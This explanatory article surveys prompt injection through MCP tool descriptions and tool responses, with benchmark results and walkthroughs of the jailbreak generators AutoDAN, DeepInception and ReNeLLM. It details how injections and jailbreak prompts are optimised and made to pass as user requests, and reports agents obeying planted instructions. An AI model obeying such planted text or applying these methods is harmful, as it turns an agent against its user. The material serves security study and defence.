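# Prompt injection through tool descriptions and tool responses in LLM agents

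## How an agent reads tool descriptions and tool responses

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM). An outsider puts an instruction in text that the model will read, and the model follows it as if it came from the user or the developer. Outsiders have far more opportunity to do this with an LLM agent than with a plain chatbot, which mostly reads what its user types. An agent works on a task in a loop, calling tools such as a file reader, a calendar or a payment service and reading what they return. Outsiders can write both the descriptions the model reads to learn what its tools do and the responses those tools return.

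Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce content that its developers trained it to refuse. It developed as a separate subject with its own methods, including generators that write jailbreak prompts automatically. Researchers have since applied those methods to agents. For example, in *We Should Identify and Mitigate Third-Party Safety Risks in MCP-Powered Agent Systems*, Fang, Yao and colleagues (2025) tried such generators in tool descriptions and responses. What an attacker can achieve there depends on how tool text reaches the model, which is easiest to see by following a single request.

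### One request, from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a report saved on disk. Before the request arrives, the host program (the desktop assistant, code editor or other application that runs the agent) gathers a definition of every available tool. Each definition contains a name, such as read_file, a description in ordinary prose of what the tool does and when to use it, and an argument schema, which lists the inputs the tool accepts and their types. For read_file, the input is a file path. In *Subverting Tool Arguments* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which uses almost the same request as an example, the host writes all the definitions into the model's system prompt, the opening block of text where a developer normally puts standing instructions.

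The companies that sell access to models describe the same arrangement. OpenAI's guide *Function calling* says that function definitions go into the system message and count toward the model's context limit (the most text it can take in at once) like any other input. Anthropic's *Define tools* gives the full layout: a sentence announcing that tools are available, formatting rules, the tool definitions, and then the developer's own system prompt.

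The user's request comes next. When the model needs a tool to answer it, the model writes a call in a fixed format, giving the tool's name and a value for each argument, here read_file and the path of the report. The host, not the model, picks the call out of the output, runs the function (or passes it to the program that can) and appends the result, here the whole report, to the conversation. The model then runs again on the full conversation, and either calls another tool or writes the summary and stops. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes this cycle as reasoning, action and observation, repeated until the task ends.

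In OpenAI's account of the cycle, the second request to the model contains the tool definitions, the original prompt, the tool call and its output. So the model processes the description of read_file again on every turn, even after the tool has run.

### One sequence of tokens

The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens, which are words and word fragments. A chat template, a set of formatting rules specific to each model, joins the system prompt, the request, the call and the report end to end. It puts a marker before each one to show its role: system, user, assistant (the model's own output) or tool. Hofer and colleagues point out that only these markers separate instructions from data. The model's architecture has no second channel for text that it should read but not obey.

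Developers train models to give the markers weight. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2026) describes the ranking, known as the instruction hierarchy. When instructions conflict, the developer's override the user's, and the user's override anything in a tool's output. The paper also explains why telling the roles apart should be easy. Modern templates mark the boundaries between messages with special tokens, which ordinary text is not supposed to be able to produce. A model only needs to find the most recent special token and read the role name that follows it, which a two-layer network could do.

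In practice, models also rely on cues other than role markers. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained small classifiers, called role probes, to identify from a model's internal activations which role it assigns to each token. They trained the probes on identical web text wrapped in different markers, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. They then tested the probes on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. Passages that the model had written as private reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% with the entire conversation wrapped in user markers.

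Ye and colleagues conclude that style outweighs the marker, but Edelman and colleagues find that the models they tested used both the content of a passage and the formatting around it, in proportions that varied by model. On either account, a model may well treat a sentence in a tool response as the user's request if it reads like one. Ye and colleagues also made 1,000 attempts to get agents to leak data. The attack worked 2% of the time where the probes measured the least confusion about roles and 70% of the time where they measured the most.

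The protection that special tokens give depends on the server that applies them. If an outsider types out the characters of a marker, the server should encode them as ordinary text. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, checked the standard setting for this on the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Those models use 67 distinct configurations, and in 33 of them, covering 255 models, the setting misses the markers that frame tool output.

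The report arrives under the tool marker, at the bottom of the hierarchy, but the description of read_file sits in the system prompt, at the top, even though the application's developer may never have seen it. The hierarchy Edelman and colleagues describe has no separate rank for text that a developer's program forwards but the developer didn't write.

### What MCP standardised, and who writes what

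That mismatch mattered less while developers wrote their own tools. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and services. Its announcement, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, presented MCP as a replacement for the separate connectors developers had been building for each data source. A tool's author now writes one program, called a server, and any application that supports the protocol can use it.

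The host sends a server the request tools/list, and the server replies with the names, descriptions and argument schemas of its tools. In the Model Context Protocol (2026) documentation, the host combines the tools of every connected server into one registry for the model. When the model later produces a call, the host sends tools/call with the arguments, and the server returns the result. The protocol lets the application decide how to arrange the text in the model's context and how much to trust any of it.

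For the request to summarise a report, authorship then looks like this:

| Text | Who writes it | When the model first reads it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The application's developer | At the start |
| Tool names, descriptions and schemas | Whoever runs each server | At the start, before any call |
| "Summarise this report" | The user | When the task begins |
| The call to read_file | The model | As it generates the call |
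| The response | The server, passing on the words of the report's author | After the call |

The last row has two writers, who pose different problems. A benign server may still deliver a planted sentence, because someone else wrote the report. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) shows that benchmarks divide along this line. In AgentDojo, a widely used test environment for agents, every tool is benign and the attack is in the data the tools return, while MCPTox and ASB include a malicious tool.

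The safety principles in the Model Context Protocol specification (2025) treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and require the host to get the user's consent before invoking any tool. Clients, the components through which a host communicates with servers, should also validate results before passing them to the model. But the validation that the specification describes in detail checks format, so a response whose schema calls for a string can pass even if the string contains a planted instruction.

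Isolation between servers has a similar limit. Under one design principle on the Model Context Protocol architecture page, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. This isolation applies between programs, but the descriptions from all the servers still appear together in the model's context.

### What the attacker controls

In the usual threat model, which follows from the table, the attacker writes a tool description, a tool response or both, but does not control the user's request, the system prompt or the model's weights. Zhan and colleagues limit the attacker further, to the contents of one tool result. In Dai and colleagues' study, the attacker writes only the description, leaving the tool's code and schema unchanged, and can reach agents by copying a popular tool and publishing the copy on an MCP marketplace.

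Hofer and colleagues assume that the attacker, despite having limited control, knows how the agent works, including its prompt templates and the tools it has. The attacker's access to the model varies. A white-box attacker has the weights and can compute which changes to a text would make the model more likely to follow injected instructions, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the replies. The attacker may also know the exact task the user will set, or may have to write one injection that works across many tasks.

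Descriptions and responses differ most in when they reach the model. Suppose an injected instruction tells the agent to end its reply with the word "marmalade". If the instruction is in the report, it has no effect unless the agent opens the report. If it is in the description of a weather tool, it is in the context from the start and can affect the summary even if the weather tool never runs. *Jumping the line*, an April 2025 post by the security firm Trail of Bits, points out that MCP's consent rule applies when a tool runs, but a description can change what the model does before then, including how it uses tools from other servers.

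A description can also interfere with the call itself. In an example from Dai and colleagues, the report is clean and the tool runs exactly as coded, but the poisoned description leads the model to fill in the path of a different file. A response arrives too late to affect the call that fetched it, but it stays in the conversation and can influence everything the model does afterwards, including its use of other tools.

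A description also has disadvantages for an attacker. It must be short (Dai and colleagues give OpenAI's limit as 1,024 characters), and its author must write it without seeing the user's request. Anyone can inspect it in advance, though they may need to do so again because MCP lets a server change its list of tools later. Some descriptions also don't load at the start. OpenAI's tool search, for example, can hold back the definitions of rarely used tools until the model searches for them. A response, by contrast, can run to many pages, and an attacker who operates the tool can tailor it to the arguments the tool has just received.

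Whether an injection is more dangerous in a tool description or a tool response seems to vary a good deal between models. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) found that moving the same injection from one to the other changed the models' safety ranking.

### How injection differs from jailbreaking

In a jailbreak, the attacker is normally the user, who wants something the model's developer has ruled out, and any harm falls on third parties or the developer. An injection through tool text comes from someone outside the conversation and usually harms the user. Fang and colleagues base their argument on this contrast. They argue that jailbreak research assumes a hostile user, whereas most users and developers want the same safe behaviour and the threat comes from a third party with its own incentives.

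Injections also differ from jailbreaks in what counts as success. A jailbreak succeeds when the model produces forbidden content, while an injection succeeds when the agent does what the attacker wanted, which may be something ordinary, such as sending an email or adding "marmalade" to a summary. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not teach it to refuse these, because they are wrong only when they come from an attacker instead of the user.

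Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as an injection when the user's message imitates a more privileged role, such as the system prompt. An attacker can also plant a request for forbidden content in a tool response, and the injection then has to get past the model's refusals too.

"Direct injection" has two meanings. Hofer and colleagues use it in the older sense, for an attack that the user types in, as opposed to indirect injection, which arrives in data the agent retrieves. Dai and colleagues use it for an undisguised malicious instruction pasted into a tool description, and Fang and colleagues use "Direct Attack" for the same kind of instruction in either a tool description or a tool response. Both of these would be indirect injection in the older sense. The second sense is the useful one for comparing attacks on tool text, because it names the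 baseline that more sophisticated methods have to beat.

### Attack success rate

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR). Sakib and colleagues write it as an average over N trials, where y is 1 if the agent carried out the attacker's goal in a trial and 0 if it did not:

ASR = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N) / N

Nearly all papers use the same formula, but they differ in how they decide when y equals 1. InjecAgent, an early benchmark for attacks through tool responses, sets y to 1 if the agent calls the attacker's chosen tool after reading the poisoned response. AgentDojo runs the whole task and then inspects the simulated environment, for example to check whether the email was sent. Fang and colleagues computed their rates with OpenAI's moderation service, a classifier for harmful content. If an injected instruction makes an agent add "marmalade" to its summary, a check written for that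 goal could count the attack as a success, while a harm classifier would almost certainly count it as a failure.

Edelman and colleagues correct the attack success rate (ASR) for what the model would have done anyway. They ran AgentDojo's malicious office tasks twice, once with the request coming from the user and once with it planted in a tool response and made to look like a user's message. Claude Sonnet 5 carried out 65.5% of the user's requests and 43.2% of the planted ones, so it complied about two thirds as often when the request was planted. Claude Opus 5 complied at about the same rate in both cases, with 28.6% for the user's requests and 29.7% for the planted ones. Opus 5 looks safer by uncorrected ASR, but only Sonnet 5 complied less often with planted requests than with the user's.

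## 2022 to 2024: plain instructions planted in tool responses

The first studies of prompt injection involved no tools. In 2022 developers built many applications by putting a fixed instruction, such as a request to correct grammar, before the user's text and sending both to GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. A user could type a new instruction instead of text to correct, and GPT-3 would often follow it. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* describes how the company privately reported the problem to OpenAI on May 3, 2022.

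In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) measured how often prompt injection worked on 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page. They tried to make each application print a string of the attacker's choosing (goal hijacking) or reveal the developer's instruction (prompt leaking). On text-davinci-002, the most capable model they tested, hijacking succeeded 58.6% of the time when the string was a hostile sentence and 70.0% when it was harmless. Their best leaking attack worked 23.6% of the time. On the smallest model, text-ada-001, hijacking succeeded in only 13.8% of trials.

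In all of these attacks the attacker was the user, which limited the damage. Someone who hijacks their own session can embarrass the developer or steal a prompt, but can't read another person's mailbox.

### Injection through fetched content

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, dropped the assumption that the attacker is the user. They put instructions in content that a model would fetch while working for someone else, and named the attack indirect prompt injection. Their main real-world target was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which ran on GPT-4 and could read whatever page the user had open in Edge. They hid instructions in a page's HTML comments, which browsers don't display. Bing Chat followed the instructions, and in most cases kept following them for the rest of the conversation. Some prompts that Bing Chat blocked when a user typed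 them were not blocked when they came from a page.

Greshake and colleagues also built test applications on GPT-4 with tools much like those agents have now: web search, email, an address book and a memory. Several demonstrations had the harmless goal of making the model talk like a pirate. In one, an already compromised model fetched a further instruction from a mock server and answered the user in a pirate accent. In another, the model saved part of the injection to its memory. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to look up their last conversation, when the accent came back. In a third demonstration, an email assistant forwarded the injected message to people in the user's address book, so the text spread like a computer worm. They compared letting a model process untrusted text to running a stranger's code.

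These demonstrations used prepared content, with the model's randomness turned off. They showed that the attack was possible but gave no success rates, so nobody could use them to compare two models. One injection, aimed at the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot, was much less effective inside a larger program.

### Two benchmarks

In *InjecAgent*, Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024) measured how often attacks succeed against agents that call tools. They wrote 17 user requests, each needing a different tool that returns text outsiders can edit, such as product reviews, shared notes or emails. They paired every request with each of 62 attacker instructions, 30 meant to harm the user directly and 32 meant to steal data, for a total of 1,054 test cases.

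The injected text appears only where a real attacker could write. In one case, the user asks for reviews of a dentist, and the tool returns each reviewer's name, rating and comment. A reviewer controls the comment, so the injected instruction fills that entire field.

InjecAgent starts with the poisoned response already in the model's context, without running the first tool call, and checks what the agent does next. In a direct-harm case, the attack succeeds if the next action is a call to the attacker's chosen tool. In a data-theft case, GPT-4 makes up the data that the tool would have returned, and the attack succeeds only if the agent then sends that data to the attacker. A program extracts the calls from the agent's output.

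The 2024 results set the baseline for later work. GPT-4 carried out the attack in 23.6% of valid runs when prompted in the ReAct format, in which the model alternates between written thoughts and actions. Adding a stock sentence that told the model to disregard its earlier instructions raised this to 47.0%. A version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had fine-tuned for tool calling was much harder to attack, at 6.6% without the sentence and 7.1% with it. Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, carried out the attack in 86.9% of runs even without the sentence. Unlike the other models, Claude 2 was harder to attack with the sentence, and its rate fell from 11.4% to 3.4%. Zhan, Liang and colleagues suspect that the stock wording made the attack easier for the model to detect.

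Because each test starts after the first call, InjecAgent cannot show whether an agent would have reached the poisoned text by itself, or whether it would still have finished the user's task. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built an environment that tests both. It simulates four applications with 74 working tools between them, and the agent chooses its own calls, as many as 18 for the longest tasks. Within each application, every user task meets every injection task:

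| Application | User tasks | Injection tasks | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

AgentDojo's simulated data contains placeholders, for instance in the body of an email or the text of a web page, and the injected text replaces them. Each user task comes with a correct sequence of tool calls. The attack code uses that sequence to pick placeholders in data the agent needs to read, so that an attack doesn't fail merely because the agent never opened the right email. Attacks on tool descriptions, known as tool poisoning, became a separate topic in 2025. Sakib and colleagues later used AgentDojo's injections to compare attacks through tool descriptions and tool responses.

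### Checking the outcome with code

For each user task and each injection task, Debenedetti and colleagues wrote a short function that inspects the environment after the run and returns true or false. Some earlier benchmarks instead had another language model read the transcript and decide, which takes less work. But a judging model also has to read the injected text, and an injection strong enough to take over the agent might also take over the judge, so the verdicts would be least reliable on the attacks that matter most.

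Checking the final state with code also separates what an agent did from what it wrote. A model may say it has sent an email without making a successful tool call. Hofer and colleagues chose AgentDojo partly because its checks distinguish hallucinated tool calls from attacks that change something.

The scoring method can change the results. *INFUSE* (2026), a later benchmark of injection through files and tool outputs, scored its attacked runs with both a model judge and a set of fixed rules. The judge counted 19.6% of the runs as compromised, while the rules counted 15.4%. That gap alone doesn't show which was more accurate. Scoring with code also has a drawback, because somebody must write a check for every goal by hand, and some goals are hard to check. A slight slant in a summary, for example, is harder to check for than a completed payment.

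A harmless example in the style of AgentDojo shows how successful attacks are counted. The user asks how many appointments they have on May 15 and wants a summary of each. An outsider has sent an invitation for that day, and its description contains a sentence telling the agent to create an event called "marmalade". The agent calls the calendar tool, and the response includes that sentence along with the day's events. If the agent obeys, the security function finds the new event in the calendar. A separate utility function checks whether the agent answered the user correctly.

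Now suppose there are ten such calendar questions. Without any attack, the agent answers eight correctly, so its benign utility is 8/10 = 80%. With the sentence planted, the ten runs turn out like this:

| | "Marmalade" event created | No such event |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered correctly | 2 | 5 |
| Question answered wrongly | 1 | 2 |

The attacker succeeded in 2 + 1 = 3 runs, so the ASR is 3/10 = 30%. AgentDojo's third measure, utility under attack, counts only runs in which the agent solved the user's task with no side effects from the attack. Here that is 5/10 = 50%, because the two runs with a correct answer and a stray event don't count. Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes report the remaining 50% as an "untargeted" attack success rate. That figure can include failures the attack didn't cause, since this agent got two of the ten questions wrong without any attack.

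These are some of the original results, for models that are now obsolete:

| Model | Benign utility | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| Command R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% |

Command R+ has by far the best security result in the last column, but it could do only a quarter of the ordinary tasks, and an agent that can't complete a user's task often can't complete an attacker's either. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and gave this as the likely reason. Capability can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3 Opus was nearly as capable as GPT-4o on this test and fell to the attack about a quarter as often.

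Success rates also depended heavily on the application. Against GPT-4o, the attack succeeded in 92% of Slack cases, perhaps because outsiders had written so much of what the Slack tools returned. The attack never achieved one travel goal, which required booking a hotel and emailing out the user's personal details, though GPT-4o often did one of the two.

### Why plain instructions worked

None of these attacks needed technical skill. They worked largely because developers train language models to follow instructions, and as Hofer and colleagues put it, a model with that training is likely to follow them whatever their source. Better training of this kind can even make the problem worse. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, planted attacks in tool responses and compared larger and smaller versions of the same models. Larger open models were better at resisting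 attempts to replace the user's task. They were worse at resisting text that resembled an ordinary user request and asked for a change to the output. On those attacks, success rose from 28.3% to 37.0% between the 7-billion- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, and from 9.7% to 16.2% between two sizes of Llama 3.1. (A model, GPT-4o-mini, judged success here, so the exact figures deserve some caution.)

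Developers can't fix this by training models to ignore every instruction in a tool response, because whether an instruction is an injection can depend on what the user asked for. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing an instruction to send a completed report to a certain address. If the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, it should send the report, but if the user wanted a summary, it should report the instruction without acting on it.

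The wording of an injection still mattered greatly in 2024. Debenedetti and colleagues compared four wordings on GPT-4o across AgentDojo. A bare to-do note succeeded 3.7% of the time, a command to drop the earlier instructions 5.4%, and the stock sentence from InjecAgent 5.7%. The most effective wording, at 47.7%, was a message that claimed to come from the user and asked for one extra job before the main task. An appendix table gives 57.7% for this wording, but that doesn't fit the paper's finding that picking the best of the four wordings for each case succeeded only 57.6% of the time.

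Ye and colleagues have since proposed a possible explanation for this, which they call role confusion, in which a model treats text that imitates the user as the user's. They tested the idea by using their role probes to score users' messages from 200 real conversations, first under the correct marker and then wrapped as tool output. If the models relied on the marker, wrapping the messages should have cut the "user" score to almost nothing. Across four open models, it stayed between 76% and 88%, and the "tool" score never passed 20%.

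Ye and colleagues tied these scores to behaviour with 1,000 data-leak attempts, in which success rose with the "user" score. They wrote 212 templates around one fixed command to upload a private file, and hid them in web pages that an agent had to summarise. The templates varied in layout, punctuation and the stated source of the text. Those that named the user as the source made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5% by score. Even among these templates, a higher score went with a higher success rate, so the probes captured more than the presence of that label.

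That evidence is correlational. To test for causation, Ye and colleagues added invented reasoning, written in the style of the model's own private notes, to harmful requests typed into a chat. When they rewrote the reasoning without that style but kept its argument, the attack success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The quality of the argument hardly mattered, since absurd justifications worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%.

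The result is strong for the four open models they ran the probes on, which have roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, but the largest commercial models may differ. Edelman and colleagues found that formatting also plays a part.

### Plain injection on current models

The fixed AgentDojo message that worked on GPT-4o nearly half the time now mostly fails. In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) found that it succeeded in 4.1% of cases on Claude Haiku 5.5 and 10.4% on Qwen3.6-35B, a fairly small open model. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that it succeeds less than 10% of the time on DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no added defence.

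Other test sets give similar results. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) reports that one of 43 attacks (2.3%) succeeded against an undefended GPT-5.6 Terra. With so few cases, the exact 95% confidence interval extends to about 12%, and the paper warns that a set this small can't rank defences on such a model. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes rerunning attacks that people had written for a 2025 injection challenge. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, including one that was graded as a success until a human check overturned the grade.

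It is harder to say how much of this is real resistance, because the AgentDojo template has been public since June 2024 and developers have had time to train against attacks like it. Damianakis and Psounis argue that as models become more resistant, a static benchmark increasingly measures how outdated its templates are. Similarly, Ye and colleagues think models have learned to recognise known attacks without learning to track where text came from. Later studies, including one by Hofer and colleagues, therefore replace the fixed wording with injections optimised by an algorithm.

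An attacker can make an injection succeed more often by changing what it asks for, without any optimisation. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of notes for a workshop that starts at 10 a.m. An injection can tell the model to abandon the announcement it is writing and print an unrelated word, or to write the same announcement with the time changed to 11. The second request stays close to what the user wanted, so a model may not detect anything wrong. On AgentDojo tasks, with one attempt each, standard goals succeeded between 0% and 2.2% of the time on models including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3. Goals that made the result subtly wrong succeeded between 3.4% and 16.4% of the time. These rates are still modest, but testing only the standard goals would have missed most of the weakness.

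Gaps in coverage are a wider problem. Chang and colleagues sorted the test cases in nine benchmarks into categories based on nine properties, such as whether the injected request is on the user's topic and whether it depends on a condition. Even with all nine benchmarks combined, 13% of the possible pairings of categories had no test.

Near-zero figures also come mostly from the newest models, and people still use older and cheaper ones. According to the model judge in *INFUSE*, attacks compromised 41.9% of runs on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview, 33.8% on GPT-4o-mini and 8.4% on Claude Haiku 4.5. But Haiku's success rate on the users' own tasks fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack. GPT-5, by contrast, often treated planted instructions as steps the job required and carried them out along with the rest of the work. It finished the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a user who looked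 only at the result would often have had no reason to suspect an attack.

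## 2023: jailbreak generators built for chatbots

In 2023 researchers still wrote their test injections by hand, but others were already publishing automated jailbreak generators, including AutoDAN, DeepInception and ReNeLLM. Fang and colleagues later tried these three in tool text.

The 2023 jailbreak generators were designed for chatbots whose user is the attacker and writes the whole prompt, which is a simpler setting than an agent. They differ most in how they find a prompt that works. AutoDAN uses the target model's probabilities to guide its search, so it needs white-box access. DeepInception and ReNeLLM don't use these probabilities. DeepInception puts every request into the same kind of fictional scenario, while ReNeLLM rewrites a request at random until another model judges that the attack has worked.

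### AutoDAN: a genetic search

AutoDAN takes its name from DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a series of prompts from 2022 that ask a chatbot to play a character with no restrictions. These prompts read naturally, but people have to write each one by hand, and they become less effective as developers update their models. GCG, a method from earlier in 2023, automates the process by using a model's gradients to choose tokens, but it tends to produce gibberish. A filter can catch this gibberish by its high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model.

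Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) designed *AutoDAN* to generate readable jailbreak prompts automatically. It searches for them with a genetic algorithm, which scores a population of candidate prompts and combines the better ones to make the next population.

An LLM creates the starting population by repeatedly revising one handwritten DAN prompt, keeping its overall logic but varying the words and sentence structure. Against Llama 2, a basic version of the search succeeded 41.5% of the time when it began with DAN, compared with 27.3% when it began with a plain instruction of similar length.

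To score a candidate, the program joins it to the harmful request and calculates how likely the target model is to begin its reply with an agreeing phrase, such as "Sure, here is how to" followed by the request. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of the phrase is a product. If t is the whole input and r₁ to r_k are the tokens of the phrase:

P(r₁ … r_k | t) = P(r₁ | t) × P(r₂ | t, r₁) × … × P(r_k | t, r₁, …, r_{k−1})

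The loss is −log P, and the fitness score S is its negative, so a higher S is better. Liu and colleagues target the opening words of the reply because a harmful request has no single correct answer, while the same kind of opening suits every request. They assume that a model that starts by agreeing will continue. *CodeChameleon* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that supports this. When the researchers supplied the agreeable opening themselves, Llama 2 models went on to produce harmful content in 88% to 99% of cases.

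The search then improves the population at two levels, starting with individual words. The program scores each word by the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, ignoring common words and proper nouns. It averages this score with the word's score from the previous round to smooth out random swings. The highest-scoring words then replace their near-synonyms in other prompts.

The second level treats a prompt as a sequence of sentences. A fixed share of the best prompts passes into the next round unchanged, so the best score never gets worse. The program fills the remaining places from parent prompts drawn at random, favouring those with higher fitness. Each parent has some chance of exchanging sentences with another parent at several points (crossover), and an LLM then has some chance of rewording the result (mutation). The search ends when the model's reply contains no phrase from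 a list of typical refusals, such as "I am sorry", or when the rounds run out.

AutoDAN needs less access than GCG because it uses no gradients, but it scores each prompt using the probability that the model assigns to words the attacker chose. Anyone running an open model can read this probability, but a chat window shows only the reply. To attack a closed model, an attacker has to run the search on an open one and hope that the prompt transfers.

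### One generation, worked through

Take a harmless target phrase, "Sure, marmalade", and treat it as two tokens. The population has three candidates, A, B and C, each two sentences long. With invented probabilities, their scores look like this:

| Candidate | P("Sure") | P("marmalade") after "Sure" | P(phrase) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
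| C | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The program starts by scoring words. If A and B contain "preserve" where C has "jam", the score for "preserve" is the average of −1.61 and −2.30, or about −1.96, and the score for "jam" is −3.91, so the program replaces "jam" with "preserve" in C. If this raises C's probability of producing the phrase from 0.02 to 0.025, C's loss falls to 3.69.

The program then selects prompts. If it carries over the best third of the population, A goes through unchanged and two places remain. In Liu and colleagues' formula, a prompt's chance of selection is e^S divided by the sum of e^S over all the prompts in the draw. Since S is the logarithm of a probability, e^S is that probability. B's chance is therefore 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.025) = 80%, and C's is 20%. Suppose the program draws each of them once.

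In the crossover step, B and C swap their second sentences to make two new prompts, D (B's first sentence and C's second) and E (C's first and B's second). An LLM rewords E slightly as a mutation. The program then scores both prompts. The phrase has a probability of 0.30 after D (a loss of 1.20) and 0.05 after E (a loss of 3.00).

The new population is A, D and E, and the best loss has fallen from 1.61 to 1.20. D beats A even though both of D's parents scored worse than A, which is why it helps to keep weaker candidates in the draw. The loss is calculated the same way for any target phrase, and it covers only the first words of the reply, so a candidate can score well whatever the model writes after them.

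### AutoDAN's results in 2023

Liu and colleagues tested the method on three open models of about 7 billion parameters, using AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests released with GCG. It succeeded 97.7% of the time on Vicuna, 98.5% on Guanaco and 60.8% on Llama 2, compared with 2.3% on Llama 2 for the original DAN prompt. These figures count any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. When an LLM checked whether each reply answered the request, the rates were 91.7%, 93.7% and 65.6%. The Llama 2 rate probably rose because some replies contained a warning followed by an answer.

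AutoDAN's prompts were far more readable than GCG's. Those written for Llama 2 had an average perplexity of 54, compared with 1,028 for GCG and 23 for the handwritten original. A perplexity filter cut GCG's success rate on Llama 2 from 45.4% to zero and had no effect on AutoDAN's.

How well jailbreak prompts transferred between models depended on which model they were optimised on. Prompts that Liu and colleagues optimised on Llama 2 worked 72.9% of the time on Vicuna and 65.8% on GPT-3.5, but prompts optimised on Vicuna worked only 6.4% of the time on Llama 2. An attacker therefore seems to do better by searching on a model that is hard to jailbreak. The search took about 12 minutes per request on a high-end GPU.

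Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) published a different method with the same name, *AutoDAN*, also in October 2023. They too wanted readable prompts that a perplexity filter would miss. Their method writes a suffix from left to right, one token at a time, instead of breeding variants of a handwritten prompt. It uses gradients to shortlist tokens that make an agreeing reply more likely and still read naturally. A figure for "AutoDAN" in a later paper could refer to either method, so it is worth checking which one the paper cites.

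### DeepInception: stories within stories

*DeepInception* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses a fixed prompt template instead of a search. The template has blanks for the request, the setting and the number of characters. It asks the model to write a story whose characters create their own stories, and so on for several layers. The request appears only as something the characters are trying to work out. Filling in the template requires no training or second model, and an attacker can send the result to any chatbot.

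The idea came from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which 65% of participants were willing to give potentially dangerous electric shocks because an authority told them to. Li and colleagues describe the model as "hypnotized", which is a loose analogy at best. They also give an explanation in terms of probability. Let X be the request, X′ the fictional frame, H′ the story text and H the harmful content:

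P(H, H′ | X, X′) = P(H | H′, X, X′) × P(H′ | X, X′)

A model may almost never produce H in response to X alone. But if it readily writes the story H′, and H naturally continues that story, both factors on the right can be large. Li and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 and found that harmful text had lower perplexity after the story than after a plain request. AutoDAN is based on a similar assumption, that early words make later ones more likely. Li and colleagues use the formula only to explain why the pattern works. Their method doesn't calculate these probabilities or adjust the prompt to raise them.

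Using several layers worked better than using one, though with too many the model sometimes lost track of the request.

A later revision of the paper reports average harmfulness scores, not success rates, on AdvBench with repeated requests removed: 71.2% for Vicuna, 42.8% for Llama 2, 55.6% for GPT-3.5, 41.6% for GPT-4 and 46.4% for GPT-4o. GPT-4 judged the harmfulness. No score in the main comparison falls below 20% and many are exactly 20.0%, so a completely harmless reply probably scores 20%, which would make the results weaker than they look. On a second test set, Jailbench, the method scored between 21.6% and 22.8% on all five models, barely above that apparent minimum. The scores rose to between 30.9% and 69.9% when a second model asked follow-up questions that pressed for details.

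Li and colleagues also tried adding a reminder to behave responsibly. It cut the score on GPT-4o from 46.4% to 20.8% and on Llama 2 from 42.8% to 20.0%, but the score on GPT-3.5 rose from 55.6% to 60.4%. They conclude that the reminder generally fails to protect models, though these results are more mixed than that.

### ReNeLLM: rewording, then nesting

*A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2023) introduced ReNeLLM, a generator that uses language models to reword harmful requests and check the results. It has six rewording methods, including shortening the request, changing the word order, misspelling sensitive words and translating some of them. For each attempt, the program randomly chooses how many methods to use and in what order, and an LLM applies them. A judging model then checks whether the result is still a harmful request. If it isn't, the program discards it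 and tries again.

The program puts each reworded request that passes this check into an ordinary task with a gap to fill, such as completing some code, filling in a table or continuing a text. For instance, a request for a marmalade recipe might become a half-finished table about cookery with a misspelt heading and an empty cell beside it. The program sends the task to the target model, and the judge checks the reply for harmful content. If the judge finds none, the program starts again from the original request, up to a set number of attempts.

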